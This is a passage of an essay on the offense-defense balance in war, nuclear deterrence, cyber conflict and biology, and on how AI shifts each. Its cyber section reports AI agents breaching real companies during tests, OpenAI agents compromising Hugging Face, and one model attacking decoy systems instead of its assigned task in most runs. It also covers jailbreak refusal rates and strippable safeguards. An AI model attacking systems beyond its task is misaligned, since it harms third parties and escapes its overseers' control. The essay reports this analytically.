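| Kharkiv, September 2022 | Ukraine | 7,400 |
| Kherson, August to November 2022 | Ukraine | 590 |
| Robotyne, June to August 2023 | Ukraine | 90 |
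| Pokrovsk, February 2024 to January 2026 | Russia | 70 |
| Chasiv Yar, February 2024 to January 2026 | Russia | 15 |
| Huliaipole, November 2025 to January 2026 | Russia | 297 |
| Oleksandrivka, January to June 2026 | Ukraine | 90 |

CSIS blames Russia's losses partly on poor training, corruption and low morale, so the casualty ratio overstates the advantage of defense. But Ukraine's attacks have been about as slow as Russia's since 2023, so Russian incompetence can't be the whole explanation. Converting the casualty ratio into a cost ratio would also require the cost of each side's drones, mines, shells and foreign aid.

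Defense did not have this advantage at the start. Russia seized roughly 115,000 square kilometers in less than five weeks in 2022, before the front had stabilized. Ukraine won back about 75,000 by November, but Russia still holds around a fifth of the country, including what it took before 2022, and its fortifications now protect its forces there. If a strong defense takes months to build, an aggressor may do best to seize land quickly and then fortify it.

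Even without nuclear weapons, destroying things has been easier than taking them. In January 2026, after repeated Russian strikes, Ukraine's energy system could meet only 60 percent of demand. Ukraine has hit refineries and rail lines deep inside Russia and caused gasoline shortages, but neither country has collapsed.

### Is the tactical defense dominant again?

Four months before the invasion, Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, predicted much of what happened on the ground. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, looked at six domains in the narrower military sense: land, sea, air, space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes radio and radar. He concluded that new technology was shifting the advantage in battle toward defenders in most of them.

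His main argument is that attackers have to move, and anything that moves gives off signals that sensors can pick up. Defenders can sit still under camouflage, watch through passive sensors and send messages by fiber-optic cable. At sea, a missile launcher can hide among buildings on the coast, but a ship can't hide. In space, an attacker could once have crippled a country by destroying a few large satellites, but now has to find and hit many small ones.

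Hammes noted exceptions to the defender's advantage. Far from shore, the attacker is favored because fewer land-based missiles can reach the fight. GPS satellites remain a weak point because banks and phone networks depend on their time signals. Temporary success in one of the six domains can also open another to attack, as when jamming blinds air defenses and lets bombers through. In 2020, Azerbaijan's attack on Armenian forces succeeded because Azerbaijan had modern weapons and ideas while the defenders relied on those of the previous century.

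Other researchers have found less change. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues examined the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan fought Armenia, and argued that drones are vulnerable to air defenses and jamming and need support from other forces to be effective. Biddle, who had long stressed how armies use their weapons, argued in 2023 that the war in Ukraine showed gradual change rather than a revolution. The table gives this view some support. Ukraine advanced about 80 times faster at Kharkiv than at Robotyne nine months later, mainly because the Russians at Robotyne were behind minefields and several lines of fortifications.

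A Ukrainian operation in September 2026 also suggests that skilled attackers can overcome drones. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Ukraine first used drones to cut Russian supply lines near Lyman, then sent infantry and armored vehicles forward while striking the Russian drone pilots who would have stopped them. The Ukrainian commander said his forces retook 107 square miles by mid-October. Russia gained only 46 square miles in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 1,874 in 2025.

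The unit that did this is one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so other units may not be able to repeat it. Hammes seems right that attacking now brings heavier losses. But those losses still depend on how well both sides prepare and fight, and an attacker that can blind the defender for a few weeks may lose much less.

### Mass, deception and command

AI could change these battles by making weapons cheaper, helping armies find or fool each other, and speeding up command. Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examine all three effects and cyber conflict in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026).

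The argument for cheap weapons uses the Lanchester square law, in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND report, gives the example of 300 excellent aircraft fighting 950 simpler ones. The better aircraft can destroy nine enemies for every one lost, so their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. The simpler aircraft win because their strength is 950², or 902,500. The researchers estimate that a modern Chinese fighter with a pilot could cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic one. If the same price gap applied in this example, the 950 simpler aircraft would cost as much as about 200 of the better ones.

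The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy, which is rarely true of forces spread over a large area. It also doesn't distinguish between attackers and defenders. Cheap robots could help a small country line its border with drones, but they could also let a larger neighbor send more drones than the small country can shoot down. A shift from quality to quantity would mostly help countries with large factories, and might make it harder for small powers to survive in a plural order.

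In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn gives two reasons why autonomous weapons may nevertheless favor defense. A defensive weapon is cheaper if it doesn't have to move, and its makers can design it for a battlefield they know. Attacking machines have to operate in unfamiliar places, where defenders can try to confuse them. But Kallenborn also warns that governments may start wars more readily if they expect to lose robots instead of soldiers.

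Hammes's case depends heavily on attackers being easy to find. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the US think tank SCSP, likewise argues that a transparent battlefield favors defense, but adds that transparency raises the risk of a preemptive strike. RAND researchers have doubted for years that the battlefield will become transparent. In *Military Deception* (2019), they suggested that AI might help those who hide as much as those who search.

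The 2026 report describes "fog of war machines," AI systems that would direct decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move troops when satellites are not overhead. It notes that no known method can always quickly combine reports from many sensors into one accurate picture. This limit may give hiding forces only limited protection, since a search that is usually right may be good enough to aim artillery. But cheap decoys could still let an attacker disguise where it is gathering its forces, which would reduce the defender's advantage.

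How armies are commanded may change less. The RAND researchers expect senior officers to keep setting goals and local units to keep deciding how to reach them, because staff at headquarters and soldiers at the front each know things the others don't. Faster planning could still help attackers more than defenders. Hammes considers coordinating an attack by land, sea, air and cyber forces far harder than coordinating a defense, so an attacker would gain more from software that made coordination easy.

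### Deterrence without a shield

No country can stop a large nuclear attack, yet no nuclear power has tried to destroy another. The usual explanation is that a government with a second-strike force can deter such an attack by threatening to retaliate.

Suppose a surprise attack destroys 99 percent of a country's 400 warheads, and the attacker's defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each of the remaining four. There is still about a one-in-three chance that at least one gets through. Few governments would accept that risk to one of their cities, and no real attacker could expect its strike and defenses to work this well.

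Submarines make the attacker's task harder still. Suppose the country keeps five at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. The attacker then has a 59 percent chance of sinking all five, and would need a 99.8 percent chance against each to raise that to 99 percent. This works like a best-shot network, because one surviving submarine may be enough. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads.

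Whether nuclear weapons favor offense therefore depends on whether deterrence counts as prevention. Interceptors are a very expensive way to prevent an attack, but a few hidden submarines may deter one while costing a tiny fraction of what the attacker would lose. However, deterrence can't stop an accidental launch, and it assumes that the other side's leaders care what happens to their country.

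### Finding what is meant to stay hidden

A country would lose this protection if an enemy could find all its submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could expose submarines and suggest that it might also locate mobile launchers on land. An AI system could search far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can.

Kallenborn describes how underwater, surface and aerial drones could carry out such a search at sea, combing the ocean together with fixed sensors and crewed submarine hunters. He thinks it would be much harder in practice, because somebody would have to run this enormous network, interpret its data and then hit every submarine at nearly the same time. Hammes expects shallow waters and narrow straits to become easier to monitor, but not the deep ocean. A navy whose submarines have to pass through a strait is therefore more exposed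 than one with ports on the open sea.

No government has publicly shown that it can track another country's whole submarine fleet, but even a partial ability could be dangerous. A country that believed half its submarines could be tracked might keep its missiles on high alert or let junior officers fire them, and either would make an accidental war more likely.

Decoys and false signals could hide a missile launcher as well as an invasion force. If AI is better at finding forces than at hiding them, it will probably strengthen conventional defense but weaken nuclear deterrence. If it is better at hiding them, the effects will probably be the reverse.

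### Missile defense and Golden Dome

Missile defense could also undermine deterrence, though so far this danger has been largely theoretical. According to War on the Rocks, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades. It has yet to show that any of its systems could intercept even one long-range missile in a real nuclear attack, when decoys would accompany the warheads.

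Golden Dome is the latest and most ambitious attempt. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 as a defense against every kind of missile from any country. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, described a more modest start in September 2026. By 2028, the Pentagon is to connect systems, most of which it already owns, to defend against an attack by a country such as North Korea or a "decapitation" strike on US leaders. A second stage, due in 2035, would add lasers and other technology that isn't ready yet.

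There is a reasonable case for the modest version. It might stop a missile launched by accident. Protecting leaders could even strengthen deterrence, because a decapitation strike aims to kill the people who would order retaliation. A shield that could stop only a few missiles would not save the United States from a full Russian attack, so Russia would have little to fear from it.

The objection to a missile shield is that its builders can't limit it to the attacks they have in mind. War on the Rocks estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles. A system that could stop those might also stop the 20 missiles a larger power had left after a US first strike. Russia and China would have to plan for that and for a larger shield. They could respond by building more missiles and decoys, which would cost both sides money without making either safer.

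The modest version may not work either. According to a forecast in War on the Rocks, the main existing US system will be able to stop only a few missiles that carry simple decoys over the next 15 years, even after planned improvements. The 2028 goal therefore looks doubtful.

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Much of the difference comes from interceptors in orbit, which would be expensive because thousands could be needed (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most would be too far from a launch site to help.

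Twelve companies won contracts to develop these interceptors. By December 2026 the Pentagon had dropped several of them, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. Guetlein has said he won't go ahead with the interceptors unless they are affordable. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for Golden Dome by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that a further $18 billion was unlikely. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January have also questioned the program's cost and purpose. For now, Golden Dome is a much smaller threat to anyone's second-strike force than the original order implied.

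### Rival states and small groups

A country with prepared defenses, enough ammunition and enough soldiers has a good chance of preventing a rival state from conquering it. Ukraine has held off a much larger neighbor, though with a great deal of foreign aid and the loss of a fifth of its territory. A country that hasn't prepared could lose that much in a few weeks. Having nuclear weapons, or a reliable ally that has them, would make conquest even less likely. But neither armies nor interceptors can keep a major nuclear power from destroying a country, so the country's survival depends on that power choosing not to.

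A small group can't conquer a country that has a working army. Insurgents sometimes take over a state, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan in 2021, but they had tens of thousands of fighters and faced a collapsing government. But small groups can do more damage than before. Ukraine's Hornet drone costs roughly $6,000, flies up to 150 kilometers and uses AI to find its target. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* warns that such technology could help non-state groups undermine the supremacy of national armies. Guarding every airport and power station against a drone like that would cost far more than buying one, so offense probably has the advantage in this kind of sabotage, though the state would survive it.

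A nuclear bomb in the hands of a small group would be much worse, and the group might have no territory to retaliate against. A missile shield would not help if the bomb arrived by truck or ship. The best protection is that a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is very hard to make and which governments guard closely. As long as that remains true, a small group has little chance of ending a plural order by military force.

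## The balance in cyber conflict

In cyber conflict, a defender has to protect every system an outsider might reach, all the time, because there is no front line where it could mass its forces.

An attacker has to find a way in, usually through a software flaw or a stolen password, and then move through the network unnoticed until it reaches what it wants. The defender has to find the flaws in its own systems, install patches (updates that fix them), watch for intruders and expel any who get in. Scholars lean toward thinking that attackers have the advantage, according to Lohn, but have reached no consensus.

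*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes most modern software as "dense" with flaws. Nobody can find and fix them all, so defenders fix the most dangerous ones and hope the rest are too hard to find.

Attacking also takes a lot of effort. The most sophisticated operations take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work. To make the enemy's radar fail on the morning of an invasion, hackers must break in long before and stay hidden. Their work may be wasted if the enemy replaces its equipment or the war plan changes. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected them to be decisive.

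Defenders can inspect every part of their own systems, while attackers see only the parts they can reach. Attackers usually have to send instructions to the programs they have planted, and defenders can sometimes spot that traffic. Companies can also warn one another about attacks, while criminals and spies find it harder to share information because they have to work in secret.

### Skill, organization and Stuxnet

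Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance depends more on skill and organization than on technology. She accepts that complicated systems have many flaws, which helps attackers. But a well-run organization can check for common errors before it releases software, keep scanning for flaws and install updates promptly. She concluded that most failures of cyber defense had been failures of management.

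Recent British figures fit her argument. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, reviewed the year to the end of August 2026 and found that 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) notes that even hackers linked to foreign states often used flaws for which a patch already existed. However, these figures come from attacks that people noticed, so they are weak evidence of how a well-run organization would fare against the best attackers.

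The balance also depends on the attacker's goal. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. She estimates that it cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. Most of the expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. Smythe likewise argues in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* that the skills needed to degrade an enemy's systems are costly enough to favor defense, and that people miss this because they lump such attacks together with spying and brief disruption.

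The United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program despite an unfavorable balance. Slayton points out that the program mattered so much to both sides that the stakes greatly exceeded the costs. A determined state may therefore sabotage a power grid even if attacking it costs more than protecting it would have.

Skilled labor was most of the cost of Stuxnet for both sides, so AI that does skilled work cheaply could help either. Unwritten knowledge should remain an obstacle for longer. But Withers suggests that an adaptable AI system might work out what it needs once inside a network, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to program every step in advance.

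### What the 2026 models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long human experts would need for each one. It then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. At the revised rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

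Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its tasks are now too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. In September 2025, Withers had still described AI that could carry out a whole attack by itself as speculative.

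These ranges are easier than a real target because the networks are small, nobody is defending them, and AISI gives the model its initial access. The security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten leading models and found more weaknesses. All ten broke in, which Ensign called a trivial task, but at least half struggled to steal passwords and move between systems consistently, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

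The strongest claim about a model's abilities comes from its developer. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that it had. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them.

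OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra and limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the rest, but they can slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense.

### Agents that reached real systems

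*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Google said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

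Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI can defeat good defenses. They are better evidence that an attack can happen without a person choosing the victim. Otto and SammyDMartin, writing in 2025 about unauthorized AI attacks, had no historical examples. These incidents are limited examples, since the models were doing hacking tests and not trying to seize power.

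OpenAI later built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test that OpenAI designed and ran itself, and it doesn't show how Astra would behave in situations OpenAI hadn't thought to test.

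### Finding flaws in order to fix them

The same skills help defenders. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers have since issued patches at record rates, and Martin reported in September that no one had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In Britain, the NCSC's Project DROMOS pilot used AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

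People still have to check those flaws, fix them and install the fixes. Until a patch is installed, it can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. Suppose a software maker releases a patch, a hospital takes 30 days to install it, and criminals need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days.

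Something like this may have happened in October 2026. Security firms using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 percent of the world's websites. After the flaws were disclosed on October 21, the web security company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks surge into the millions. The Straits Times says it isn't clear whether the attackers used AI, and most of the attempts may well have failed. But website owners had very little time to install the patch.

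The price of AI also affects the balance. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, partly because automated security tools have been cheap to run across a whole network. The best new models cost more to run, and they do better when they run for longer. If a thorough search of one program cost $20, a company with 500 programs could search them all for $10,000. If it cost $20,000, the company would have to pay $10 million, while an attacker could pick one program and pay $20,000.

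Prices for a given level of ability have fallen at least tenfold a year, so the $20,000 search might cost $200 two years later. By then, though, a well-funded attacker could buy a better search. The cost is easier to bear for widely used software, whose maker can search it once and send the repair to every customer, than for a program that only one water company uses.

### Chismon's warning

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI can easily check whether it has broken in, but a defender's AI often can't check whether it has kept intruders out, because a quiet network may still contain one nobody has noticed.

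Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a bad repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched repair, except that they can't reprimand an attacker. A person therefore has to approve defensive actions and answer for them, which takes time.

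Withers had made much the same argument a year earlier. He added that attackers could turn automated defenses against their owners. If an AI system can lock out anyone who behaves suspiciously, an attacker might trick it into locking out the staff.

The argument is convincing for defenses that act on a live network but weaker for software still in development. A programmer can run a repaired program on a test machine, check that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works, and try again if it doesn't. An AI system that repairs software at this stage gets nearly as clear a signal as one that attacks it, and a mistake does little harm.

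It also understates what attackers have to lose. A criminal who fails at one company can try the next, but a spy who makes a mistake may lose access that took months to gain. AI attackers currently make some obvious mistakes. The security firm Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as files of fake passwords, 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human hackers. Horizon3 promotes decoys as a defense, so the exact figures deserve some caution. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* also notes that AI attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity.

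The lack of a matching rise in attacks is modest evidence against the idea that AI has already given attackers a large advantage. The evidence covers only a few months, and successful espionage may go unnoticed for years. Criminals may also have had no need for AI while their old methods still worked. In its November review, the NCSC found that none of the AI use it had seen in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible.

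The agency's head, Richard Horne, still sees a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, because AI can find long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. He made this forecast while asking organizations to spend more on security, but the PHP episode suggests it is reasonable.

### While old software is exposed, and afterwards

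AI could help attackers for several years even if it helps both sides equally in the end. Suppose the software a country relies on has 1,000 flaws. Each year defenders fix 10 percent of them and programmers add 100 new ones, so the total stays the same. Attackers find 1 percent, or ten flaws, each year. Then AI makes both sides five times better, so defenders fix 50 percent a year and attackers find 5 percent. The table shows how many flaws attackers find per year at each point. The last column covers 1,000 flaws in old equipment that nobody updates.

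| Time | Software with regular updates | The same, if AI also doubles the number of new flaws | Equipment that nobody updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| When AI arrives | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One year later | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Two years later | 20 | 28 | 50 |
| Four years later | 13 | 22 | 50 |
| Long run | 10 | 20 | 50 |

With regular updates, the danger jumps at first because attackers can search decades of old code at once, before defenders have time to repair it. The number of flaws then falls toward 200, and attackers again find ten a year. For the old equipment, the danger never returns to its earlier level. The early jump and later fall resemble the scaling model described earlier, in which growth on both sides helps attackers before it helps defenders. The NCSC worries about a similar gap between rich organizations, which it expects to gain most from AI, and those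 with old technology and little money.

Withers is less optimistic about the long run. He thinks complex software has so many flaws that stronger tools will keep finding more, at least while people write software as they do now. But defenders may not need to find every flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, and the best model available to attackers can find 50 of them. Defenders with a stronger model that finds 200, including all 50, can shut the attackers out by fixing those 200, even though 9,800 flaws remain. If the defenders' model misses any of the 50, the attackers still have a way in.

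Withers says it is an open question whether stronger models reliably find every flaw that weaker ones do. Among human experts, a less skilled researcher sometimes notices a flaw that a better one missed. The answer matters a great deal for programs that give defenders early access to new models.

Defenders could also add fewer flaws in the first place. In the example, if programmers added 50 a year instead of 100, attackers would eventually find only five. The NCSC thinks that finding and patching flaws by hand can't keep up with AI, so the long-term goal should be technology that prevents whole classes of flaws. Some programming languages already prevent common mistakes in how a program uses memory.

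In formal verification, engineers write a precise description of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. They have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, while a web browser has millions. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce the work this takes. However, a proof doesn't catch mistakes in the description, and it can't stop an employee from giving a password to a criminal. Verified software also can't protect a water pump that runs on 20-year-old software until someone replaces the pump.

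The years before these repairs are finished could be dangerous for rival states. Withers warns that a weaker state might attack while a stronger one is still adapting to new technology, and that the stronger one might strike first because it feels exposed. A government that has secretly collected flaws in its rival's power grid may expect AI to find and fix them soon. If it thinks war is likely anyway, it has a reason to exploit them before they are fixed.

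## The balance in biology

A browser's maker can send every user a fix for a dangerous flaw within hours. Protecting people from a new pathogen takes far longer, because scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make millions of doses, and millions of people have to agree to take one. Meanwhile, the pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, without further effort from whoever released it.

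aghuff's *The Defender's Advantage* compares the 326 days that the first COVID-19 vaccine took with the 100-day target of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund. Suppose scientists identify a new disease when 100 people have it, and infections double every ten days. After 100 days there would be about 100,000 infections. If nothing slowed the disease, it would reach everyone on Earth well before day 326.

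### Five asymmetries

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND set out the fullest case that biology favors offense in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). They identify five asymmetries, which Turner (2025) summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four of them favor attackers:

- **Speed.** Pathogens spread faster than people can develop, approve and distribute treatments.
- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions, and governments have to keep paying for them.
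- **Choice.** An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens or an altered one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- **Failure.** An attacker can fail and try again, but a single failure of defense could be catastrophic.

The fifth asymmetry, access to tools and knowledge, favors defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and equipment than terrorists, and they can work openly. This advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and easier to use.

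Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, calls the RAND paper the most detailed investigation he has seen of why biology favors attackers. But the paper lists advantages without measuring them, and one large advantage could outweigh several small ones.

A rough calculation supports the asymmetry in cost. If a pathogen costs $500,000 to make and one attempt in 100 starts an epidemic, a group would have to spend $50 million per epidemic on average. A $5 billion vaccine program would still cost 100 times as much. The asymmetry in tolerance for failure is less convincing. A terrorist who fails may go to prison, and an outbreak that gets past the first defenses can still be stopped before it becomes a pandemic. In 2003, health authorities stopped SARS after it had infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries.

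### What AI does for attackers

AI models contain a great deal of knowledge about biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. It is much less clear whether this knowledge would help someone make a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory work and testing.

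Researchers try to measure this with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Laws and treaties restrict what they can test, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the real work. Bengio and colleagues report that early studies found little or no effect, but the samples were small and the models soon became outdated. A more recent study found that AI without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a weapon.

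The best evidence from an actual laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use mid-2025 AI models and a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group.

That is about four people against five. With so few successes, the result is consistent with AI having nearly tripled the novices' chances or cut them by three quarters. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so AI may have given some help. The firmest finding is that more than nine in ten novices failed, with or without AI. But a real attacker could take longer than they did, or recruit a trained biologist.

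Some researchers think the need for hands-on skill is overrated as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, found that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a virus. They point out that people have taught themselves other difficult technical skills from written instructions. However, their evidence concerns the quality of the advice, whereas Hong's novices had to carry out advice in a lab.

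Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the public has mostly the developers' own judgments of them. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Guerra said in August that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

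An attacker may be able to avoid the safeguards on leading models by using other models. Guerra's team found that some models anyone can download are about as capable as the leading ones and have safeguards that are easy and cheap to remove. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools that found only 3 percent had any safeguards.

Screening by companies that sell DNA is another barrier, but it also has to be updated constantly. In late 2025, researchers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026).

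War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* takes the middle position that current AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent new ones from scratch or replace the supplies needed to make them. Researchers have used AI to generate a heavily modified virus, but it infects bacteria, not people. If this position is right, the near-term threat looks much like that of natural pandemics, and the same defenses should work against both.

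### What AI does for defenders

The same tools can help people find treatments. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't offer this ability to general users of its most capable model, because protein design could also assist dangerous research. Safeguards against attackers can therefore slow defenders down, as they can in cyber conflict.

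AI could also notice an outbreak sooner by spotting unusual patterns in human, animal and plant health records. If infections double every ten days, detecting an outbreak 30 days earlier means defenders face an eighth as many cases.

Faster vaccine design may help less. According to War on the Rocks, scientists can already design the code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. Most of the 326 days went to other work, such as clinical trials and manufacturing. AI may shorten some of that work, but it can't administer vaccines or make people trust them.

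### Barriers that work on any pathogen

A vaccine trains the body to recognize a particular pathogen or a few related ones. An attacker who knows that people have the vaccine can choose another pathogen or try to alter the first. *Countermeasures and substitution effects in biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a large weapons program may be more likely to try altering the pathogen. Many Soviet scientists seem to have specialized in a single microbe, so they might have preferred to alter it to evade a vaccine rather than switch to another.

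Air filters trap particles whatever they contain, and germicidal light works on a broad range of microbes because it damages their genetic material or proteins. People can install both before they know what the next pathogen will be. This removes much of the attacker's advantage in speed and choice of pathogen, which comes mostly from defenders having to respond to each pathogen separately. Filters and germicidal light do little against diseases that don't spread through the air.

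An N95 respirator must stop at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test, though it protects less if it fits badly. Room filters dilute the pathogen in the air. If fresh air replaces the air in a room twice an hour, adding a filter that cleans it another four times an hour means an infected person's germs build up to a third of the level they would reach without the filter.

Far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for skin and eyes at low doses, can do much more under ideal conditions. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) sprayed bacteria into a ventilated test room. Five lamps reduced the level of live bacteria by 98.4 percent, as much as 184 additional air changes per hour would have.

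Results in everyday settings have been weaker. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults* (Shoubridge et al., 2025) tested ultraviolet units in Australian nursing homes. Respiratory infections fell by roughly a tenth, but in the main analysis this could have been due to chance. The units cleaned the air only in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere.

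Protection lapses when people take off their masks or leave clean rooms, as the nursing homes illustrate. Suppose each person with a new disease infects four others, two at home and two elsewhere. Respirators block 90 percent of infections outside the home, but nobody wears them at home. Cleaner air prevents 60 percent of infections everywhere. The table shows what would happen to an outbreak of 100 cases if nothing else limited its growth.

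| Defense | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 105 million |
| Respirators outside the home | 2.2 | 266,000 |
| Cleaner air everywhere | 1.6 | 11,000 |
| Both | 0.88 | 28 |

Neither defense stops the outbreak by itself, but together they do, because each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average. Imperfect defenses are enough if they push that number below one. Anything that slows the spread also gives scientists more time to make a vaccine. If infections doubled every 20 days instead of every ten, 100 cases would become 3,200 after 100 days instead of about 100,000.

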